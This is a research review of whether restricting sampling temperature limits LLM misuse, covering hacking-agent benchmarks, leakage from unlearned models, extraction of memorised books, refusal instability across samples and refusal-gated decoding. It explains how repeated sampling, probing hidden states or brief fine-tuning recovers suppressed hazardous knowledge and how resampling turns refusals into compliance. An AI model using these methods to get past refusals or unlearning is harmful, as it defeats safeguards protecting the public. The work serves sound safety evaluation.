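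*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet could work out the hidden rules of a system by experimenting on it. It compared temperature 0 with a higher setting in 36 combinations of model and task. Scores at the two settings differed by less than ten points in 33 of them, and temperature 0 sometimes scored higher and sometimes lower.

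The best recent evidence for premise 1 comes from *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), which estimated the best temperature for each question separately. On questions about what people believe about other people's beliefs, the average best temperature for GPT OSS 20B rose from 0.93 for the easiest questions to 1.50 for the hardest, and three other models showed the same trend. On programming problems the rise was gentle, and it appeared only after excluding questions whose best temperature was near 0. Together with the higher rate of loops on hard problems, this suggests that randomness helps most near the limit of a model's ability. However, a best temperature of 1.5 does not show how much worse a model would perform at 0, and the difference might be very small if accuracy changes little with temperature.

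One reason the most capable models are missing from much of this evidence is that outsiders can no longer set the temperature of many hosted models to 0. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, ignores any custom value, according to Google Cloud. The developers of these models could still run the comparison internally.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Few published studies compare temperatures on dangerous tasks, and most of those concern cybersecurity. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 hacking challenges to agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run commands and see the results. To solve each challenge, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a practice system.

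Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 of the 50 challenges at T = 1, its best result, and fewer at intermediate temperatures. GPT-4.1 solved 20 at T = 1 and at most 21 at any temperature, with little variation between 0 and 1. The top-p results may be more informative about a strict restriction, because p = 0.25 is close to greedy decoding: any leading token with a probability of at least 25% becomes the only choice. Claude 4 Sonnet still solved about 32 to 34 challenges with p between 0.25 and 0.85.

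Severely restricting randomness appears to have lowered the score of the strongest model in the study by four to six challenges out of 38. Shao and colleagues attribute the better result at full randomness to more exploratory reasoning. They may be right, but they scored only one attempt per challenge, so luck could explain part of such a small gap.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report a joint exercise by government AI institutes from several countries. The institutes tested two models on two sets of hacking challenges, with ten attempts per task, at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One model did best around 0.85 to 1.0 and the other at 0.55. Both did relatively well at or below 0.85, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues suggest that too much variety may lead an agent into unproductive searches. The exercise did not test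 greedy decoding, so its results apply only to mild restrictions, and they give no reason to think such restrictions would limit hacking ability.

*PentestEval* (2025) split penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, into stages and scored each one separately. Average scores at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 never differed by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting a generated attack program to work was hard at every temperature, with scores of 0.26 or 0.27.

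The evidence for biology is less direct. *EpiQAL* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread, and found that accuracy at temperatures 0 and 0.3 differed by less than 1% on average. Both temperatures are low, and answering such questions is very different from making a pathogen. The hacking challenges also provide some evidence about autonomous work, since the agent must work through many steps without help, but they are short compared with a project that lasts days.

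Ordinary benchmarks can fill part of this gap. The purpose of a program that exploits a flaw should not change how temperature affects the chance that it runs. It seems reasonable to expect the programming results to carry over to malicious code when the model complies, and the multiple-choice results to factual knowledge about weapons. The inference is weaker for long projects. An agent that sees an error message can correct itself, which may make a bad early choice less damaging, but it can also repeat a failed command for hours. Testing premise 1 on such projects would require greedy and sampled runs of the same agent, scored without counting refusals as failures.

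### Would looping last as a safeguard?

Looping is the clearest way low temperature reduces ability, so a supporter of decoding restrictions might hope to rely on it. There is reason to think some looping will persist. Pipis and colleagues suggest that even a very large model may loop on a sufficiently hard problem, and reinforcement learning does not always reduce looping. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped at almost the same rate, 45% with a light round of reinforcement learning and 43% without it.

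Most of the evidence suggests that looping under greedy decoding is a fault developers can reduce. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its greedy responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned perfectly, it would have looped as rarely as its teacher. In the task with five equally good exits, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour exits not yet tried. Under greedy decoding, the new model reached the goal every time and never tried the same exit twice. That was a toy problem, but a training method in *Beyond Sharpening* had a similar effect on a real model. The method targeted overlong responses and cut the share of greedy responses that hit the length limit from 25.4% to 16.9%.

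A loop may also start too late to protect anyone. Phi-4-reasoning often gave its answer before getting stuck repeating a sentence about how it would present that answer. If the answer had been dangerous, the user would already have had it. Software can also detect loops easily, as Pipis and colleagues' counting rule shows, so a user's program could stop the model and ask for an answer based on the working so far.

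The restriction would also have to be severe. Google Cloud advises users of some of its models to raise the temperature to at least 0.1 if the model gets stuck in endless output. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, loops became rarer with each increase in temperature, so a provider that wanted to keep the loops would have to hold the temperature near 0 for everyone, including people with harmless mathematics problems. Those customers would complain, and the developer would have a strong reason to fix the looping in the next model.

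## Rare outputs that greedy decoding hides

Mathematics and programming exercises test skills that developers try to strengthen, whereas they may train a model not to give answers that contain dangerous knowledge. The model could still have a low probability of giving such an answer, and greedy decoding would then hide it, as premise 1 predicts. The best evidence on this comes from models trained to forget something and from passages that models memorised during training.

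### Checking whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information from a finished model and leave the rest intact. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would be more reliable, but it is too expensive for a large model. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of the answers in a "forget set" while trying to preserve performance on a "retain set". Researchers then usually ask the model about the forget set once, with greedy decoding.

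In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated these checks with random sampling, using three standard tests and small open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget 20 of them, who account for 400 questions. MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news articles. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the study used its biology questions.

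For each question they generated 200 responses and gave each a score S between 0 and 1 for how fully it revealed the forgotten answer. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing response among k attempts:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

On TOFU, a response scores 1 if it implies the right answer and 0 otherwise, so leak@k is pass@k for unwanted answers, averaged over the questions. The table gives the TOFU results in per cent, with the sampled columns at T = 1 without top-p. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods, and the retrained model was trained without data on the 20 authors.

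| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

For the original model and GradDiff, greedy decoding revealed more than a single random sample did. With NPO, the two revealed almost the same amount, which seems to be evidence that randomness makes no difference to a user with one attempt.

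The average hides a large change in which questions leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the 400 questions by their greedy response. For 81% of them the greedy response was safe, and for 19% it gave the answer away. Under sampling, average leakage on the safe questions rose from 0 to 0.107, while on the unsafe ones it fell from 1 to 0.624. The overall average is then

$$0.81 \times 0.107 + 0.19 \times 0.624 = 0.205$$

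compared with 0.19 under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore hid a modest chance of leakage on 324 questions and made leakage certain on the other 76. The first effect supports premise 1, and the second is what happens when the unwanted answer is already the model's favourite.

Repeated attempts upset this balance because they reveal the hidden answers without making the certain ones any worse. The totals in the split match NPO's, and NPO leaked on 74.5% of all questions (about 298) within 128 samples. Even if these included all 76 unsafe questions, more than two-thirds of the "safe" ones must also have leaked.

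On the biology questions in WMDP, the outcome depended on the unlearning method. With RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject, written answers leaked almost nothing at T = 0.2 and top-p = 0.2, but at T = 1 without top-p, leakage clearly grew with the number of attempts. Multiple-choice scores followed the same trend, but they are weaker evidence because guessing at random among four options gives a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries.

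NPO leaked nothing on WMDP at any setting, apparently because it had damaged the model. Many of the model's answers were gibberish or strings of placeholder symbols. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original. Unlearning can evidently prevent sampling from recovering an answer, though here the model also lost much of its usefulness on the subject.

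### How one early token unlocks the rest

Most of the difficulty in recovering a hidden answer seems to lie in its first few tokens. One MUSE-News question is about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 responses to it from an unlearned model, and two contained the price. In those two, the digit 4 after the pound sign had an average probability of only 18%, while later tokens in the price averaged 64% and 86%. The exact figures mean little with so few responses. Unlearning can produce this pattern by making a model less likely to begin an answer while leaving the later tokens likely once it has begun. Greedy decoding never picks the unlikely early token, so it doesn't produce the rest of the answer.

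Tiwari and Suh found the same pattern on a larger scale in text that models had memorised. In four-token names of people, places and organisations, the last token was on average 5 to 10 times as probable as the first. In 50-token passages, it was only about 1.1 times as probable. So the effect may be strong for a short fact, such as a name or a price, and much weaker for a long text, where the model has many chances to make a mistake after starting correctly.

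Models have trouble recovering from an early wrong token. Tiwari and Suh found that for 85% to 95% of names, allowing one or two wrong tokens did not raise the chance of extraction, because the model seldom produced the remaining tokens correctly after an incorrect one. Earlier studies had counted partial matches as well as exact ones, assuming that a text is easier to extract if a few tokens may be wrong.

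### Settings that kept answers hidden

The TOFU results include some good evidence for restricting decoding. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw no considerable leakage from any of the models at T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.2. With top-p still at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly constant as the number of attempts grew, even at T = 1. "No leakage" must mean no growth beyond the greedy level, since NPO already leaked 19% of the answers under greedy decoding. Still, the restriction removed nearly all the benefit of asking again without requiring full greedy decoding.

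Top-p sampling at p = 0.2 is close to greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature alone was much less effective at suppressing correct answers. At T = 0.2 without top-p, the model unlearned with NPO produced the correct name of one invented author among 128 samples. With p = 0.2 at the same temperature, it gave only a wrong name. Several MUSE-News answers also appeared at T = 0.2 without top-p. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding when asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, but each produced the right answer, 669, within 64 samples.

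A temperature of 0.2 makes very rare tokens almost impossible to sample. These answers still appeared, which suggests that their decisive tokens were not much less likely than the top-ranked ones. If the odds against such a token are 2 to 1 at T = 1, then T = 0.2 raises them to 32 to 1, and the token still has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. Greedy decoding therefore hid some answers that were not very rare, because their decisive tokens ranked second.

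Top-p was less reliable on MUSE-News than on TOFU. Raising the temperature to 1 increased leakage on MUSE-News even with p = 0.2, possibly because unlearning had left the models so uncertain that at some steps no token reached 20% probability and several stayed available. A provider could close that gap by using full greedy decoding, but the model would then always give the answer it already favours.

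### Leakage or lucky guesses

All of these results need to be compared with those of the retrained model, which had never seen the 20 invented authors yet answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. It must have been guessing, probably with help from the 180 other author profiles in its training data. An author's genre, for example, is easy to guess in a few tries. BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below the retrained model's score, so that figure alone cannot show that the model retains the information it was meant to forget. NPO scored about 4 percentage points above the retrained model with one sample and about 12 points above it with 128.

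The MUSE-News examples have the same problem. The retrained model also produced 669 within 64 samples, and 669 is a natural guess for the successor to route 666. In two other examples, it correctly answered that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes of data from a Russian arms manufacturer and that Vodafone planned to cut 11,000 jobs. The model could have guessed 100 because it is a round number. The Vodafone figure is harder to guess, but the model may have learned it from other text.

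Some of the TOFU examples do look like real leakage. One question asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a particular date. The retrained model, which had never seen the name, wrongly answered "Amos Golan" even in the most revealing of its 128 samples. The NPO model gave the same wrong name at p = 0.2, but without top-p it gave the correct one, Moshe Ben-David. A full name is hard to guess, so the correct answer was probably leaked.

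In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model with public training data, and gave it the first 50 tokens of each passage in two sets from Wikipedia. The model had seen the 5,000 passages in one set during training, but not the 5,000 newer passages in the other. Its probabilities for the unseen passages show how predictable ordinary text is. A passage counts as memorised only if its probability exceeds a threshold set from those probabilities, at a false-positive rate the researcher picks in advance.

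Short matches were weaker evidence of memorisation than long ones. With greedy decoding, the model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the seen passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single match, on text that the model had probably seen elsewhere. Most TOFU and MUSE-News answers are short, so a comparison with a model that never saw them is essential.

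A lucky guess can be as harmful as a recalled fact, but only if the user can recognise that it is correct. Someone who samples 64 different answers and has no way to check them has learned very little. Sampling therefore helps most when users can check the answers, and it may give them correct answers that the model never learned.

### Text memorised in training

Language models memorise some passages of their training data without anyone intending it. Researchers have usually measured this by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether its greedy response matches the next 50 tokens exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposed instead measuring how many attempts a user would need for a given chance of obtaining the passage. A researcher can calculate this by running the real passage through the model once and multiplying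 the probabilities of its tokens, without repeated sampling.

In 2024, Tiwari and Suh applied a measure of this kind to two early open-weight models, Llama and OPT. On a single attempt, greedy decoding recovered more passages than any random method. But most random methods overtook it within about 20 attempts. The fastest took three attempts and the slowest took 81. A user could extract up to 2.14 times as many passages with 30 attempts as with one.

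Cooper and colleagues applied the same approach to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. As a control, they tested books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the book, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. Greedy decoding always reproduces a passage whose probability is above 50%, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above 50% and is therefore the most likely at its step. Removing randomness would therefore make the model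 certain to reproduce over two-fifths of the book's passages when prompted with the text before them.

The researchers then recovered a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its opening words. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and involves no randomness. The generated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. No other book they tried gave such an extreme result, but this one shows that a model can produce unwanted text without random sampling.

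When greedy decoding fails to reproduce a memorised passage exactly, it may still produce a close copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model reproduced exactly with a probability of 14.3%. The greedy response was a slightly altered version of the passage, so the traditional test counted the passage as safe. The near copies that the researchers found had a combined probability of 72%.

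They then tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, with and without an allowance for up to five changed, added or missing tokens.

| Match required | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

When only exact copies counted, greedy decoding found 43% of the passages that the probability measure found, and 63% when near copies also counted. The second comparison seems more relevant to dangerous knowledge, since a small change in punctuation does not make accurate instructions safe. A passage that reaches the 0.1% threshold can differ from the model's most likely token at no more than 9 of its 50 positions. But the gap between greedy decoding and the probability measure grew with model size, so greedy tests may understate memorisation more for larger models.

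Ordinary sampling also fails to reveal much of what a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B gave many passages of *The Da Vinci Code* tiny probabilities that were still higher than any it gave to original text in a newer book by the same author. By this standard, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but a user could extract exact copies of only 12.3% with 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Restricting decoding adds no meaningful protection for such text, because users could not in practice have extracted it by ordinary sampling.

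### Removal and concealment

Sampling can reveal information that remains in a model, but the information may remain even if no sample reveals it. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that pass through its layers, and the last step converts the final one into token scores. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for forgotten answers in the hidden states. For each layer, they trained a small decoder on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%.

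A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 when asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John, but the decoder attached to one of its later layers returned the correct year, 2005. On WMDP, the decoder recovered substantial hazardous content from models unlearned with three methods, including NPO, even though their answers leaked almost nothing. NPO's damaged model had also seemed safe under repeated sampling. A decoder trained on most of the forget set may learn to guess some of the rest, so some of the recovered material could be lucky guesses here too.

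The softmax formula shows how information can be present and yet have no effect on the output. Suppose that the hidden state carries a fact in such a way that changing it adds the same constant *c* to every token's score. Then

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the probabilities stay as they were. No temperature and no number of samples would reveal the fact, although anyone able to read the hidden state could find it. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that the hidden state can hold any amount of information about an answer while the output reveals none.

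Brief further training on a small part of the material that models had been trained to forget often restored much of it. On a MUSE-News test of exact recall, the model unlearned with NPO went from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Models unlearned with two other methods scored well above the original, so the extra training must have taught them some of the text again. But such a large recovery from so little material is hard to explain if unlearning had erased everything.

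Better unlearning reduces leakage by changing the model itself. RULE, a method in *Leak@k*, repeatedly samples from the model, collects the responses that leak and trains against them. On TOFU it cut leakage within 128 attempts to 4.1%, and the model still did well on the authors it was supposed to remember. On MUSE-News it cut leakage only to 68%, though this was still the lowest of the methods compared. The TOFU figure is far below the 62.2% for the model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. RULE therefore seems to have steered the model away from correct answers, including lucky guesses, which a model could do while still encoding the facts.

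Restricting decoding leaves the hidden information in the model's parameters. It can make an unlearned model appear to have lost that information as long as the provider controls the sampling rule and users find no other way to get the suppressed answer, such as a different prompt. If the provider restores the temperature setting or someone else obtains the parameters, the answers that sampling can produce become available again without further training.

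## Whether temperature changes refusals

A model may have dangerous knowledge that its developers never tried to remove, and only its refusals keep that knowledge from users. If premise 1 is true, such a model should nearly always refuse a dangerous request under greedy decoding and comply only in occasional random samples. Researchers have tested this by sending models harmful requests at several temperatures and counting how often they comply. Some found that temperature made almost no difference, while others found that models became less safe or less consistent as it rose.

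These findings are mostly consistent because the studies measured different things. A model's average compliance rate can stay the same while the number of requests it sometimes complies with doubles.

### How a refusal begins

The first few tokens usually determine whether a response is a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It refused 91 of them under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". A response that opens this way naturally continues as a refusal. Across seven models, only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals started as if to comply and declined later.

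Whether a model will refuse is largely predictable before it generates the first token. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. For all seven models, when given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would not, the classifier gave the refused prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time.

Random sampling can still change the outcome by picking an unusual token near the start. On prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples at T = 2 differed from the greedy response within the first four tokens, though most of these were still refusals. For the harmful requests among these prompts, raising T from 1 to 2 reduced the share of samples that opened with a standard refusal phrase from 72.5% to 47.3%, but increased the share of coherent answers that did not refuse only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

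Temperature matters most when the decision is close. Suppose whether the model refuses depends only on the first token, and a refusal has a probability of 95% at T = 1, or odds of 19 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to about 4.4 to 1, and the chance of compliance rises from 5% to 19%. If the probability of refusal at T = 1 is 99.99%, the chance of compliance at T = 2 is only 1%.

Greedy decoding can turn some close decisions into consistent refusals and others into consistent compliance, so the average compliance rate may stay the same. For example, a model might always refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests, refuse another ten with a probability of 60%, and comply with the last ten with a probability of 60%. At T = 1 it complies with 10% of requests on average. Under greedy decoding it refuses the first 90 and complies with the last ten, which is also 10%. But if a user sends each request five times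 at T = 1, about 19 of the 100 will get at least one compliant response, compared with ten under greedy decoding.

### Average rates of compliance

An early comparison found that temperature had little effect on the average refusal rate. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics and tested 56 models, mostly at T = 0.7. They repeated the test on six open-weight models with greedy decoding, which removes sampling randomness. Four complied slightly more often, including Vicuna-7B, which went from 32% to 37%, and the other two complied two or three percentage points less often. Xie and colleagues concluded that greedy decoding had no significant effect on refusals.

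*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuned models at temperatures 0 and 0.7. It reports that the higher temperature always made responses from Llama-based models more harmful on average, but had no discernible effect on those from Mistral-based models.

The average may change more above T = 1. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B at a range of temperatures with top-p set to 0.9. Up to T = 1, 3.0% to 4.1% of its responses to *SORRY-Bench* requests were unsafe, as were 5.2% to 6.4% of its responses to a second set. At T = 1.3 the rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%, and by T = 1.6 the model was producing degenerate text. The differences below T = 1 are about the size of the experiment's noise. Two greedy runs of the same model gave unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0% on the first set, and little more than 60%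 of their responses were identical.

Reasoning models may be more sensitive to temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trained such models to decide whether a request was safe before reasoning about it. Unsafe responses still became more common as temperature rose, and on the harder set of requests they increased sharply above T = 0.8. Raising top-p or top-k had a milder effect.

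Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *SafeChain* that reasoning models become less safe at higher temperatures. They sampled five responses to each request and measured the share of requests for which all five were safe. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this share fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

The share of requests that get five safe responses in a row is very sensitive to variation between attempts. If every request has a 90% chance of a safe response on each attempt, only about 59% of requests will get five in a row. If greedy decoding instead gave safe responses to the same 90% of requests every time, the average would be the same, but 90% of requests would get five in a row. A drop in this share therefore does not by itself show that the average response has become more dangerous.

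Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result in another comparison, which tested 12 reasoning models on two sets of requests with greedy decoding and with random sampling, mostly at the developers' usual settings. The average response was safer with random sampling in 16 of the 24 cases. On one set, the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 84.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 93.7% of the time with sampling. The sampled tests used a smaller selection of the requests, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that greedy decoding generally made these models safer.

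The results may be mixed because a reasoning model writes a long text before its answer, so its first tokens have less influence on whether it refuses. When Jiang and colleagues scored the reasoning and the answer separately for the DeepSeek models, 22% of the responses to one set of requests had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, and 1.7% had safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer.

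The evidence that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces average compliance is weak. The evidence for avoiding temperatures well above 1 is better, but a provider could do that by capping the temperature, without changing ordinary sampling. Some older models may have been much more sensitive to generation settings. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites 2023 research by Huang and colleagues in which changing these settings could raise the rate of misaligned responses from 0% to over 95%.

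### Refusals that change between samples

The effect of temperature is clearer when researchers look at each request separately. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

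Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of that variation comes from the different temperatures, so Larsen also compared the five seeds at each temperature. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
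| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

On average, 7.8% of requests changed label at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. But full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help with the request.

The average is also a poor measure of how many requests could succeed. Larsen tested four models on 876 requests. In 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs, about 13%, the model complied fully at least once in 20 attempts.

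Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar contrast in a larger experiment. They tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and at three levels of numerical precision, since providers often store parameters at lower precision to save memory. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. Average success rates for harmful requests changed only modestly with temperature. But DFR, their measure of unstable decisions (apparently "decision flip rate", the share of requests whose outcome changes between samples), reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1 in the models they call vulnerable. Lower precision was usually harmless and did not systematically add to the effect of temperature.

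Hosted models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* compared generation settings for models that included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and several versions of Grok. For each of 12 models, the average success rate of harmful requests differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between settings. Agreement between settings on individual requests was only moderate, with a median of 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

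These figures partly reflect measurement error. Under ideal greedy decoding no request would change label, so the 7.8% in Larsen's study must come from small differences in the servers' arithmetic and from inconsistent labelling. Qwen 2.5 had 81 changes at T = 0, and in at least nine of them the judge had given different labels to identical responses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* gives more reason to doubt such figures. It examined 63 apparent changes in behaviour when a server processed the same prompts under different conditions, and found that only 17 were genuine.

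Many of the changes Larsen counted were also between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the share of requests with changed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowers the share to 17.8%. Either way, labels still changed for a sizeable minority of requests, and the increase with temperature is too large and too consistent across the four models to come only from labelling errors.

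Most of the unstable requests were not among the most dangerous. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests with openly harmful words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get more consistent responses. Developers presumably train models hardest on the clearest dangers, which would leave fewer of those requests near the line between refusal and compliance, where sampling can change the outcome.

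Premise 1 is therefore partly right about willingness. A model that narrowly refuses a request under greedy decoding may comply in some sampled answers, so testers who never sample can miss this. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluations using only greedy answers overestimate a model's resistance to misuse. But greedy decoding also makes a model always comply with requests it narrowly accepts, which is probably why the average changes so little.

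### Using greedy decoding only for refusals

A provider could try to keep the hidden compliance from appearing in outputs without making responses to other requests worse. Howard and colleagues designed a method for this, called refusal-gated decoding, to let people use high temperatures, which give more varied writing, without weakening refusals.

The model starts a response with greedy decoding. After each token, a program compares the text so far with a list of common ways to begin a refusal. If the text no longer matches any of them, the program discards it and starts again from the original prompt, with random sampling at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy response and the user receives that refusal. Since the new response keeps none of the greedy tokens, responses to all other prompts have exactly the same probabilities as under ordinary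 sampling.

Howard and colleagues tested the method on seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. At T = 2, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and refusal-gated decoding kept 98.3%. The difference was larger over several attempts. The table gives the percentage of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

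| Model | Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | Ordinary sampling, T = 2 | Refusal-gated, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

The figures for ordinary sampling at T = 1 are good evidence for premise 1. They show that a model that refuses under greedy decoding can still have a real chance of responding differently at a temperature people use. But a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, so the table overstates how often users would have received dangerous help.

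When the model does not refuse a prompt, the program usually discards only one to three tokens, and the typical response takes 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Generating a complete greedy response before sampling would take almost twice as long as ordinary sampling. The program misses some refusals, mainly because they begin in unexpected ways, for example by changing the subject or criticising the request. The model then answers by random sampling, and in most of these cases it refuses anyway.

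Refusal-gated decoding also blocks some harmless requests. When a model refuses one by mistake, random sampling gives the user another chance at an answer, but refusal-gated decoding returns the same refusal every time. Compared with ordinary sampling at T = 2, it reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

Howard and colleagues also checked whether high temperatures made harmless answers harmful. They took prompts whose greedy response was harmless and sampled new responses at T = 2. Even at this extreme temperature, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the new responses were harmful, depending on the model. This suggests that a general restriction would remove little danger from such prompts. However, most of these prompts were harmless requests, so the low rate is weaker evidence about dangerous requests that a model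 happens to answer safely. A few prompts could also have a much higher rate than the average.

### Gating compared with a general restriction

Refusal-gated decoding uses the greedy response only when it is a refusal. If the greedy response complies, the model samples a response at random and may still refuse. A general restriction would apply greedy decoding to every prompt.

In the 100-request example, ordinary sampling at T = 1 and greedy decoding both led to 10% compliance. Refusal-gated decoding would lower this to 6% if the program recognised every refusal. The model would always refuse the ten requests that it leans towards refusing, and would still refuse the other ten close ones 40% of the time. In the real results, refusal-gated decoding also produced the most refusals, but by a smaller margin. On 1,000 harmful requests from one set, Gemma-4-12B refused 75.7% with ordinary sampling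 at T = 2, 76.9% with greedy decoding and 78.1% with refusal-gated decoding.

The method therefore gets most of the safety benefit of greedy decoding, while at least 98% of the prompts that the model would answer still get ordinary sampling. This weakens the case for restricting everyone's settings to protect refusals. A provider worried that random sampling will lead the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse could check whether the model refuses under greedy decoding, and leave the temperature unchanged for users who want varied stories or several attempts at a math problem.

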